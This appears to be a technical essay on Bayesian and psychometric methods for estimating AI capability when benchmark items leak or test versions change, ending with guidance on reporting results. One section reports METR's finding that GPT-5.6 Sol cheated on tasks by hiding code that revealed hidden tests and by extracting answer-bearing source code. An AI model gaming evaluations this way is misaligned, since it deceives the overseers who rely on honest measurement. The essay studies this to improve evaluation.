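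This reply works only when the errors concern each item's chance of success and the answers remain independent. A test with 200 items has about 10⁶⁰ possible answer sheets, and any particular one is extremely improbable. If the evaluator allows small errors in the joint probabilities of whole answer sheets, a tiny change to the probability of the observed sheet can reverse the posterior, just as the gap did. Scores on a continuous scale, such as the benchmark percentages in the Epoch index, are closer to the setting of the theorem. An evaluator who defends a model as approximately right therefore has to specify which errors are possible and show that the estimate holds up under them.

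### Sets of probabilities

If the problem is that a single probability distribution is more precise than the evaluator's beliefs, the evaluator can replace it with a credal set, which is a set of distributions, usually closed and convex. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) gives the standard way to learn with such a set, which is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The result is a range of posterior probabilities.

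Suppose a system has solved 60% of 20,000 benchmark items, and the evaluator knows only that the leaked share is between 0 and 45%. If the system always solves leaked items, its capability is 0.60 with no leak and 0.27 with a leak of 45%. A set of estimates, one for each possible share, therefore ranges from 0.27 to 0.60, and collecting more answers to the old test won't narrow that range. Reporting the range is more honest than reporting a single interval around 0.60.

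Updating each member separately can leave the range of estimates almost as wide as before, even when better evidence arrives. Suppose the system now solves 50 out of 100 fresh items. The member with a 45% leak gave this result a probability about 100,000 times lower than a member with a capability estimate of 0.50. Updating never removes the member with the 45% leak, and its estimate barely moves from 0.27 because 20,000 old answers outweigh 100 fresh ones. An evaluator could discard members that predict badly, but this needs a further rule.

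Infra-Bayesianism deals with this differently. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis is a set, and it can be correct about some features of the world while leaving others open. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the set's members, called a-measures, each have a probabilistic component and an offset. To evaluate an action, the agent adds each member's offset to the expected payoff under that member and takes the lowest total.

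When an observation arrives, the probabilistic part of each member keeps only the weight that the member assigned to what happened, and the offset absorbs the expected payoff under that member in the cases that didn't happen. The agent does not rescale each member separately, so if a member assigned the observation very little probability, the agent's next action makes little difference to that member's total. This records how well each member predicted the data without requiring a prior over the members.

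Every version of this approach has to limit the size of the set. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) acknowledges the criticism that representing ignorance by a set can make it impossible to learn from data. If the set contains every prior over a success rate, some priors are concentrated almost entirely near 0.1 and others near 0.9, and after 120 successes in 200 trials the posterior estimates still range from 0 to 1. The paper recommends sets that express near-ignorance instead. For example, an evaluator could allow every Beta prior that carries as much weight as two observations. These priors allow any expected success rate between 0 and 1 before the test, but after the same 200 trials their estimates range only from 0.594 to 0.604. The set of leaked shares can't be narrowed in this way, because its width comes from missing evidence about the leak.

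The worst case depends on the decision. If the estimated capability ranges from 0.27 to 0.60, a regulator worried about a dangerous skill should plan for 0.60, while a hospital that wants to rely on the system should plan for 0.27. Acting on the worst case also has a drawback, because if the true capability is 0.50, the hospital may turn down a system that would have served it well.

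## Repairs and what each one fixes

Leaked test data or a revised test can make a posterior wrong in three ways. It may measure the wrong thing, because the statistical model has no parameter for capability on fresh tasks. It may settle far from the true capability, or its interval may be too narrow or too wide for the real error. Most repairs correct only one or two of these problems.

| Repair | Spread | Centre | Meaning |
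|---|---|---|---|
| Put a prior on the leaked share | Corrected | Depends on the prior | Corrected |
| Add fresh items | Corrected | Corrected if difficulty matches | Corrected for the stated population |
| Link versions through unchanged (anchor) items | Too narrow unless linking error is added | Corrected if the anchors are sound | Scores become comparable, nothing more |
| Let parameters change over time | Corrected | Corrected only with an anchor | Unchanged |
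| Give all answers less weight (tempering, coarsening) | Corrected | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Give surprising answers less weight (robust losses) | Needs calibration | Sometimes corrected | Unchanged |

### A prior on the leaked share

The mixture formula can be solved for p, the accuracy on unseen items:

p = (score − cm) / (1 − c)

With a score of 0.705 and an accuracy of m = 0.95 on leaked items, p is 0.705 if no items leaked and 0.54 if 40% of them did. An evaluator who knows only that c is between 0 and 0.4 can conclude that p is between 0.54 and 0.705. Adding more old items would not narrow this range.

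Within the range, the estimate of p depends on the prior for the leaked share c, even when the formula and data are the same. Suppose the evaluator has so many old answers that the score is practically exact, and starts with a uniform prior on p. If the prior on c is uniform from 0 to 0.4, the posterior mean of p is 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.70. If the evaluator instead expects a leak of about 5%, with a Beta(1, 19) prior on c, the mean is 0.69 and the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.70. If 30% of the items had in fact leaked, p would be 0.60, which the second interval excludes.

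The value of m is also uncertain, but it matters less. In the fine-tuning experiment by Chai and colleagues, the contaminated Mistral model solved 89% of the leaked MMLU items and 98% of the leaked TruthfulQA items. With c = 0.4, using these rates as m gives p = 0.58 and p = 0.52, respectively.

An evaluator who would rather not guess m can use two limits. A system cannot solve more than all of the leaked items, and a leak should not make an item harder, so m is between p and 1. If at most a share C of the test leaked, then

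(score − C) / (1 − C) ≤ p ≤ score

For C = 0.4, this gives 0.51 to 0.705. Knowing the direction of the error keeps the range much narrower. A traditional sensitivity analysis, as Jewson describes, may use ε-contamination, in which a share ε of the data can come from any source. With ε = 0.4, the system might have failed every contaminated item, so the upper limit for p would rise to 1.

The bounds also show how much disclosure helps. If a developer can demonstrate that no more than 5% of the test leaked, the range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.705. This is narrower than the sampling error of a 1,000-item test, so a credible statement about training data can improve the estimate more than adding thousands of old items.

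Chai and colleagues object to removing the leaked items, which looks simpler than modelling them, because no detector finds every leaked item and the filtered test is no longer the same benchmark. Suppose 30% of the items leaked, and a detector removes 60% of those along with 10% of the clean ones. The leaked share falls to 16% and the score to about 0.66, so roughly half of the inflation remains. If the detector tends to flag clean questions that are easy for the system, the remaining test is too hard and the score can be too low.

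Other methods leave the test unchanged and try to suppress memorised answers while the system runs. Chai and colleagues tested one called TED, which samples many outputs and recalibrates them. On leaked TruthfulQA items, it lowered the contaminated Mistral model's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.54, while the uncontaminated control scored 0.29. On leaked MMLU items, it lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.22, while the control scored 0.45. TED corrected far too little on TruthfulQA and far too much on MMLU, and an evaluator without a control couldn't tell which had happened.

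Chai and colleagues propose DeconIEP, a method that slightly alters the numerical representation of each question before the system processes it. They train the alterations to make the system answer more like an earlier, less contaminated version of itself. They report that this removes much of the score inflation with little loss of performance on clean data. The method requires access to the system's weights, and pulling the system towards its earlier version could also hide real improvement.

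### Fresh items

Fresh items measure p directly. If a system solves 60% of 200 fresh items, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 0.035, and the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.67. This interval is a little narrower than the range that old items could give if up to 40% of them had leaked, no matter how many old items were used.

The evaluator should not simply pool the two sets. Suppose the system solved 1,410 of 2,000 old items and 120 of the 200 fresh ones. The pooled rate is 0.695, because the old items outnumber the fresh ones ten to one. Instead, the evaluator can give each set its own likelihood and multiply them:

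p¹²⁰(1 − p)⁸⁰ × q¹⁴¹⁰(1 − q)⁵⁹⁰, where q = (1 − c)p + cm

With m = 0.95 and all values of the leaked share c from 0 to 0.4 equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean of p is about 0.61 and the interval is about 0.55 to 0.67. The 2,000 old items do little more than raise the lower end of the interval. The fresh items also narrow the range for c, which is now probably between 0.1 and 0.4.

The old items are more informative when the evaluator has good reason to set a low upper limit on c. If a developer claims that at most 5% of the test leaked, the old items alone put p near 0.70, and the evaluator can use the fresh items to check the claim. A fresh score of 0.60 would be more than two and a half standard errors below the lowest value the claim allows.

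Comparing scores on fresh and old items assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Near a 60% success rate, items a quarter of a unit harder on the logistic scale lower the score by about 6 points, which is almost two standard errors with 200 items. Writing more items to the same flawed specification would not reduce the error from this mismatch. An evaluator can estimate that error by giving both sets to systems whose training ended before either set appeared, as the GSM1k team did with two old language models.

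Writing new items also takes a lot of work. An evaluator who discarded drafts at the same rate as the GSM1k team would need to write about 350 to get 200 usable items, even for school arithmetic. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Items are no longer fresh once a commercial provider has seen them, so an evaluator who tests four releases a year and retires each set of 200 after one use needs 800 new items a year.

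Adaptive testing can make a private collection last longer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used answers from more than 3,000 language models to estimate item parameters for five benchmarks. Their method, ATLAS, tests a system one item at a time. It updates the ability estimate after each answer, picks the next item at random from the five that would be most informative at that ability, and stops once the standard error is small enough. It needed 30 to 89 items per benchmark. With a private collection, each provider would see only a few dozen items. Estimating the item parameters takes many systems, but evaluators can run open-weight models on their own computers without revealing the items.

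New items make the estimate meaningful again only for the population of items that their specification describes. If the old benchmark tested a narrow skill, a new version written to the same specification will also test only that skill. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that a very long test has a standard error close to zero, but that no set of items can be proven to represent a trait like mathematical reasoning, which applies in endlessly many situations.

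### Anchor items

Evaluators who replace part of a test need to put old and new scores on the same scale. Educational testers do this with anchor items, which stay the same across versions. METR's two task suites share 102 unchanged tasks that could serve as anchors.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), adapted a standard technique from educational testing, fixed-parameter calibration, to language models. Their IRT formula gives each system several abilities and each item a discrimination for every ability:

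chance of success = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + u)

The intercept u is higher for easier items. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect many reference systems' answers to the first dataset and estimate all of its item parameters.
2. Group items with similar parameters into clusters, choose the most representative item in each cluster as an anchor, and freeze its parameters.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate the parameters of its items while holding all earlier anchors fixed, then choose anchors from the new dataset in the same way.
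4. Give a new system only the accumulated anchors, estimate its abilities from them, and predict its score on every full dataset.

The frozen parameters keep the scale fixed. Re-estimating everything whenever a dataset arrives takes more computation each time and shifts the scale, so earlier ability estimates can't be compared with new ones.

Habba and colleagues tested the method on 395 models with six datasets and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted score was typically within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full score. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on the six datasets was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for a plain average over 100 random questions. The advantage was larger with 25 questions (0.88 against 0.82) and nearly disappeared with 200. Choosing the most discriminating items as anchors gave much larger errors,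 because those items cover only a narrow part of the scale. On the six datasets, the method needed about 100 reference models to be reliable, more than most leaderboards of leading systems contain.

The error did not grow as Habba and colleagues added more datasets. But they simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order, so the anchors could not leak or go out of date between steps. They also predicted the full score on the same benchmarks, so if a benchmark had leaked, an accurate prediction would reproduce the inflated score. The error of 2 to 3 points therefore measures only the accuracy lost by using a shorter test, and the error in a capability estimate could be much larger.

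Li and colleagues found that item parameters estimated from one group of models transferred reasonably well to newer models and to families left out of the estimation, which is some evidence that the parameters are stable over time. They also checked whether IRT models fit the answers, which earlier work on shortened benchmarks had not reported. TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimates up to 15 abilities from only 395 models, had fit errors in the hundreds on a measure where 0.10 counts as poor. Such extreme values suggest that the data could not determine so many abilities, and in that case the ability estimates can mean little even if the method predicts scores well.

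Systems can also do the work of anchors. Li and colleagues estimated parameters for separate groups of items, then lined up the groups using the fact that the same models had answered all of them. Suppose the models have a mean ability of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale, and a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the new one. An evaluator then converts new values to old ones with

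old = 1.25 × new + 0.575

A downloaded system makes a good anchor because items that leak after its training cannot change its weights. But the conversion becomes unreliable if the new test is so hard that the old systems fail almost all of it.

### When anchors leak

Score gains from leaked anchors look like gains in ability. Suppose a test has 20 anchors of difficulty 0, and four of them leak and become two units easier for the latest systems. A system of ability 0 now solves about 58% of the anchors instead of 50%, so its estimated ability rises to about 0.3. If the evaluator uses these systems to estimate the difficulty of new items, those estimates will also be 0.3 too high. The new items will then overestimate the ability of later systems by 0.3 units, even if those systems never saw the leaked anchors.

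The evaluator can check for leaked anchors by re-estimating each anchor's difficulty from the latest systems, holding the others fixed, and comparing it with the old value. Leaked anchors make sound ones look harder than before, so it works best to remove only the anchor that moved most and then repeat the calculation. The standard error of an item's difficulty is about 0.2 units with 100 systems of suitable ability, so a shift of two units is obvious. With ten systems it is about 0.6, and only large shifts stand out.

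Comparing the anchors with one another fails if most of them have leaked, because the few sound ones then look like the faulty ones. If all the anchors become easier by the same amount, the results look the same as a rise in ability. The evaluator can still detect this by using only old downloaded systems, which had no access to the leak, to estimate how difficult the new items are. The evaluator then estimates each new system's ability twice, once from the anchors and once from the new items. If the anchors give higher estimates across many systems, this suggests that they have leaked or that developers have trained on similar tasks.

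Even sound anchors leave some linking error. Suppose each anchor's difficulty moves at random between versions, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 20 anchors, the error in the link has a standard deviation of 0.3/√20, or 0.07. The variances of independent errors add, so after nine links the standard deviation triples to 0.2, or about 5 percentage points near a 60% success rate. A bias grows faster because it always has the same sign. If slow leakage adds 0.05 at each link, the total after nine links is 0.45, or about 10 points. Running the same downloaded systems on the first and last versions links the two directly and avoids this accumulation.

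Fixed-parameter calibration treats the anchors' parameters as exact, so an interval based on it leaves out the linking error. The evaluator has to add that error separately.

### Parameters that change over time

Instead of keeping the parameters fixed, an evaluator can let them move. The simplest state-space model lets ability take a random step between test dates:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + a random step with mean 0 and standard deviation s

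chance of success at time t = σ(θₜ − b)

At each date, the evaluator widens the last posterior to allow for a change in capability since the previous date, then applies Bayes' rule to the new answers. This method suits a commercial service that the provider may update without notice, but not downloaded weights. Those cannot change, so any drift in their scores comes from the test.

Discounting old data has a similar effect. The evaluator raises the likelihood of each answer to a power that shrinks with its age, such as 0.995 for the previous trial, 0.995² for the one before, and so on. The answers together then never count for more than 200 trials. In the earlier drift example, a system passed 40% of 2,000 trials before a new harness raised its pass rate to 80%. After 500 more trials, the ordinary estimate would be about 0.48, while the discounted one would be about 0.77. However, the discounted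 estimate's interval never becomes narrower than about ±0.055, even if nothing changes again.

Neither method can distinguish a change in the system from a change in the test. In the one-parameter IRT form, which Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) calls the Rasch model, predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If both can drift, their changes cannot be separated, however many answers are collected.

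Suppose a system's score rises from 50% to 62%, so ability minus difficulty has risen by 0.49. If the prior gives steps in ability a standard deviation of 0.4 and steps in the test's overall difficulty a standard deviation of 0.2, the posterior splits the change in proportion to the variances, 0.16 to 0.04. The system's share is 0.39 and the test's is 0.10. Swapping the two standard deviations would reverse these shares. In both cases, an uncertainty of about ±0.35 remains however many answers the evaluator collects.

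To separate changes in the test from changes in ability, the evaluator has to hold something fixed. Leaks only make items easier, so they violate the common assumption that individual items drift but their average difficulty does not. A better anchor is a downloaded system that the evaluator tests again at each date. If its score rises from 50% to 55%, the test has become easier by 0.2, and the other system's ability has risen by only 0.29. Retesting the downloaded system detects a change in the harness or grader, but it does not detect a leak that made items easier only for newer systems. The evaluator needs private items to detect that kind of leak.

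### Tempered and coarsened posteriors

The remaining repairs keep the statistical model and the data, and change the update itself. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, which is usually less than 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)ʷ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the posterior equals the prior. With w = 0.5, 120 successes in 200 trials count as 60 in 100.

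Jewson reviews several ways to choose w. Some match the information the data would be expected to provide, some use resampled data, and others aim for intervals that cover their target at the stated rate over repeated tests. For one parameter and a large sample, the exponent that gives coverage at the stated rate is V/J, in the notation of the sandwich variance. On the leaked IRT test, this is 0.125/0.177, or 0.71, which widens the posterior's standard deviation from 0.14 to the correct 0.17. With several parameters, one exponent generally cannot correct all their intervals.

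Tempering does not move the centre, because the value that maximises the likelihood also maximises any positive power of it. On that test the posterior stays near 1.17, although the true ability is 0. Tempering does give the prior more influence, but this helps only if the prior happens to favour the truth. The evaluator could lower the power w until the interval reached 0, but that would take a w of about 0.06, so that 400 items counted as 22. The interval would then also extend up to about 2.3, and its upper half would be wasted, because a leak cannot make a system look less able than it is.

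Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a reason for choosing a particular exponent. Ordinary updating conditions on the exact data, and so assumes that the model produced them. Their coarsened posterior conditions only on the observed data being close to data that the model could have produced. If closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the allowed distance has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

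w = 1 / (1 + n/α)

The n answers then count as n × w answers, which is never more than α. For success rates near one half, Miller and Dunson suggest α = 1/(2ε²), where ε is how far the corruption might shift the rate. If ε is 0.02, α is 1,250.

They illustrate this with a test of whether a success rate is exactly 0.5. Slight corruption makes the data look like draws with a rate of 0.51. As the sample grows, the ordinary posterior rejects 0.5 with near-certainty, while the coarsened posterior with a tolerance of 0.02 still favours it. If the observed rate is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects 0.5.

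This is useful when the errors are small and could go in either direction, such as slight differences in how a grader reads answers. A leak is harder to handle. Tolerating the 0.105 inflation in the score of 0.705 requires an α of about 45. Even 2,000 answers then count as only 44, and the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.84. It contains the true value of 0.60 but is centred on the inflated score. The bounds of 0.54 and 0.705 are better because they reflect the fact that leaks raise scores. Miller and Dunson say that anyone who can easily model the corruption should do that instead.

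### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the exponent from the data. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a list of exponents. For each one, it goes through the answers in order and performs these steps:

1. Compute the tempered posterior from the answers so far.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random from that posterior and calculate the log-loss it would be expected to have on the next answer.
3. Add this to the running total.

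SafeBayes then selects the exponent with the lowest total. Scoring one random hypothesis at a time penalises a posterior that spreads its probability over many poor hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian method would score the average prediction of all the hypotheses. In the regression experiment, that average has an excellent log-loss even when most of the individual hypotheses are poor, so the ordinary method wrongly favours an exponent close to 1. In one version of the experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4 and predicted much better than standard Bayes.

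SafeBayes therefore repairs a posterior that fails to concentrate. The two ways of scoring nearly agree when the posterior is narrow, and Grünwald and van Ommen note that their method chooses a small exponent only when the standard posterior is not concentrated. After a few hundred items, the posterior on a leaked test is narrow but centered on the wrong value, so SafeBayes would leave it almost unchanged and would not correct the error. The method might help an evaluator who averages over many IRT models with different numbers of abilities.

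### Robust losses

A robust loss can move the centre because it limits the influence of surprising answers, which can dominate an ordinary fit. The β-divergence, also called the density power divergence, replaces the log-loss with

loss = −p(y | θ)^β / β + (sum over all possible answers of p(· | θ)^(1 + β)) / (1 + β)

Here y is the observed answer. In effect, each answer's usual weight in the estimate is multiplied by its predicted probability raised to the power β, and the sum in the formula keeps the estimate correct when the model is correct. With β = 0.5, an answer with a predicted probability of 1% has a tenth of its usual weight. As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary likelihood estimation. A larger β gives more protection against contamination but uses clean data less efficiently.

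Whether this helps with a leak depends on which answers look surprising. Suppose a test has 190 items of difficulty 0 and ten of difficulty 5, and all ten hard items have leaked. A system of ability 0 solves half of the easier items and every hard one. The ordinary likelihood gives an ability estimate of about 0.21. With β = 0.5 the estimate is about 0.03, because a success with a predicted probability below 1% gets very little weight.

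The same loss makes the estimate worse on the earlier leaked test, where half the items had difficulty −2 and half had +2. The ordinary fit gave an ability of 1.17, and the robust loss with β = 0.5 raises it to about 1.41. Three tenths of the hard items had leaked, which raised the fitted ability enough that successes on hard items no longer looked unusual. At an ability of 1.17, the model predicts a 30% chance of success on a hard item but only a 4% chance of failure on an easy one. The robust loss therefore discounts failures on easy items most, although they were the best evidence that the system was less able than it seemed.

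With a robust loss, the evaluator has to calibrate the posterior's width separately. Jewson notes that a popular way to do this is with an exponent like the one in tempering.

*Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (Itaya and Hayashi, 2025) applies the idea to estimating item difficulties. Its method compares whole answer patterns, so the weight it gives to one answer depends on how the same respondent did on the other items. In simulations with 500 or 1,000 respondents, some of whom guessed at random, it estimated difficulties more accurately than existing methods across a range of conditions. Guesses made up 3% to 15% of all answers in the scenarios where guessing did not depend on ability.

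Those results favour robust estimation when unusual answers are scattered among a minority of respondents. A leak could look like that at first, when only a few systems have seen an item and their correct answers to it are inconsistent with their other answers. Once most new systems have trained on the item, correct answers from these systems become the normal pattern, and the method may give less weight to the systems that never saw it.

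## What an evaluator should report

A reader who sees only a percentage cannot make any of these adjustments. To correct a score for leaked items, the reader needs some idea of how many leaked, and to compare it with last year's score, the reader needs to know whether the harness or the grader has changed.

Published results seldom include all the settings needed to replicate them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other party's score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the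 paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures cover only what was entered into shared databases, and some of the missing settings may be in appendices that nobody entered.

### The reporting list

Each entry in the table answers a failure described in the earlier sections.

| What to report | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| The estimand, with an error bar that matches it | An interval for the test's own questions passes for one about similar questions |
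| Versions of the tasks, harness and grader | A change in the test looks like a change in the system |
| Exposure status of the items: private, public since a given date, or unknown | Memorised answers count as capability |
| Results on private or fresh items beside those on public ones | A leak inflates the score by an unknown amount |
| Number of configurations tried, and how the evaluator chose one | The best score was partly luck |
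| Linking error | A trend across test versions looks more precise than it is |
| Range across reasonable statistical models, apart from the sampling interval | The estimate depends on a formula that may be wrong |
| Predictive checks, including failed ones | The fitted model reproduces the total score but not the pattern of answers |
| Answers to each item | Faulty items disappear in the average |
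| New results for old systems when the suite changes | A revised suite makes progress look faster or slower |

The right error bar depends on the quantity the evaluator is estimating. When NIST compared several methods on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the usual error bar (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) was valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

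The name of a benchmark is often too vague to identify the test. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to a single section of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in that family. The answer format matters too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which OpenAI reported that its o1 model and the later o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 then scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores in the easier format may have been too close to their ceiling to show the gain, although the question set had also changed slightly.

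Evaluators should report the sampling interval separately from the range of estimates across statistical models, because narrowing them takes different methods. Suppose the sampling margin is ±4 points and three reasonable statistical models give estimates of 58%, 61% and 65%. Testing four times as many items would halve the margin but leave the estimates about as far apart. If the evaluator combines both into one interval, readers won't know that more testing of the same kind can't resolve the disagreement between the estimates.

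Outsiders can redo the analysis if the evaluator publishes item-level answers. METR publishes its raw data and code, so anyone who doubts its logistic curve can fit a different one. It also keeps the estimates from both of its task suites on the same page and lists its corrections by date. NIST used the answers of 22 models to estimate how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for them, which it could not have done with average scores alone. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

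### Reporting the best of many configurations

Evaluators often try several prompts or tools and report the highest score. This makes the reported score too high on average, as does choosing among versions of a system.

On the earlier 200-item test, a system always solves half of the items and solves each of the others one time in five. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts that don't change these chances, every prompt has a true accuracy of 0.60, and its score varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 20 scores averages about 0.637, which is 1.87 standard deviations above the true accuracy. In about 40% of cases, the usual 95% interval for benchmark accuracy around the highest score would lie wholly above 0.60. Rerunning the highest-scoring prompt on the same items would remove this error. Real prompts also differ in which items they suit, and only new items can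 correct for that.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the problem the winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking. They argue that the quantity of interest is the performance of the whole procedure: run the search with a given budget, deploy what it returns, and measure success on fresh tasks. Their method, SIREN, works as follows:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of configurations.
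2. Take a pool of items that the search did not use, and split it at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Give each configuration a weight based on its result on the scoring part, and use these weights to average the results on the held-out part.
4. Repeat with other splits and average the answers.
5. Randomly reweight the items many times to see how much the estimate varies, including the variation that comes from the choice of weights.

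In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, reporting the winner's score could change whether a tuned prompt appeared to beat the default one.

The guarantee behind SIREN's intervals holds only for large pools of items. It treats the shortlist of configurations as fixed, so it does not cover the luck involved in finding them. It also requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, which rules out using only the top-scoring configuration. In the main experiments, the weight is proportional to e raised to the score, with scores between 0 and 1. If one prompt scores 0.70 and nine others score 0.60, the best prompt gets a weight of only 11%, and the estimate is about 0.61, close to the result of choosing a prompt at random. A sharper weighting is possible, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity they estimate may differ from the performance of the configuration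 that the search returns.

If an evaluator intends to use only the best prompt, it is simpler to choose that prompt on one set of items and test it once on another. METR similarly picks a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then runs the system on a larger, separate test set.

Evaluators are often right to search for a good configuration, especially when they want to know what a dangerous system could achieve at its best. The guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this search can overfit, and recommends recording each change to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then count the attempts from this record.

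The systems with published estimates are also a selected sample. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has a figure it can "stand behind", and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. This policy is reasonable, but if the most capable systems are also the hardest to score, a trend fitted to the published figures will miss them.

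### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

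The estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores the attempts in which it detected cheating.

| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The tasks, the harness and the model's attempts are the same in every row, yet the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The sampling interval in the first row spans only a factor of eight. METR also warns that its suite is unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, so the two larger figures show little more than that the result is longer than these tasks can measure.

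Counting cheating as failure estimates how well the system does within the rules, on the pessimistic assumption that it would have failed every such task if it had worked honestly. Counting cheating as success estimates how often the system reaches the required result by any means. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the remaining ones, so the estimate is too high if the system cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

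Averaging the figures would not answer any of these questions. If we take the last figure as exactly 270 hours, the arithmetic mean is about 117 hours and the geometric mean about 60, and no way of scoring the attempts produces either. Bayesian weights would not help, because the scoring rules define different estimands, not rival hypotheses about the data, and no number of attempts can show which estimand a reader should care about.

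The standard figure alone would also have been misleading. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older system, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. With all three figures, a reader can see that the treatment of cheating affects the estimate more than anything METR could have measured more precisely. A useful next experiment would be to fix the bugs and run the same tasks again. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions are worth testing too.

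Some decisions still need one number, as when a law sets a threshold or a buyer has to rank five systems. The decision-maker should choose the scoring rule that matches the use, preferably before seeing the results. A company that wants software written within its rules should use 11.3 hours. A security team worried about what the system can achieve by any means should plan for the highest figure.

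If it is unclear whether success by cheating would carry over to real work, the probability that the horizon exceeds a threshold is more useful than an average horizon. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours. If cheating does not carry over, METR's first interval, read loosely as a probability statement, gives a 2.5% chance that the horizon is longer than 40 hours. If cheating does carry over, the horizon is almost certainly longer than that. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that cheating carries over would therefore put the probability of exceeding the threshold at 0.8 × 2.5% + 20%, or 22%. Nearly all of the 22% comes from the evaluator's 20% estimate, so the report should state that this estimate is a judgement.

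METR did not choose a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because extrapolating it would predict no jump whether or not one had occurred. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the scores OpenAI supplied.

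### What current guidance covers

NIST AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, covers the statistical items on the list best. It argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and state which kind of accuracy they are estimating. The mixed models it recommends also provide some ways to check those assumptions, though better error bars do not correct for leaked test data.

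NIST AI 800-2 covers the whole evaluation process, from choosing a benchmark to publishing the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a preliminary draft, released in January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. The International Network's guide of July 2026 still cites the draft. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends quantifying uncertainty, qualifying claims and considering the release of item-level results. It also lists publishing transcripts of the system's work as an emerging practice. The draft warns that the statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and task environment, which comes close to recommending that evaluators report a range of results across conditions.

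The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft treats reliability as an extra. They want evaluators to run each task several times (they used five runs), reword the instructions, and report the worst failures as well as the average. They also want evaluators to compare each system's stated confidence with its results. Grading errors distort this comparison, because a system that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, the scores for predicting failure improved for almost every system. Their proposals would help readers separate inconsistency within items from differences between items, but do not address leaks or changes between test versions.

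The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft. It recommends scoring all systems with the same criteria and graders, and checking automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. It also tells evaluators to consider contamination when they select a benchmark. But its scope excludes the interpretation of results, where linking error and the choice of statistical model would belong.

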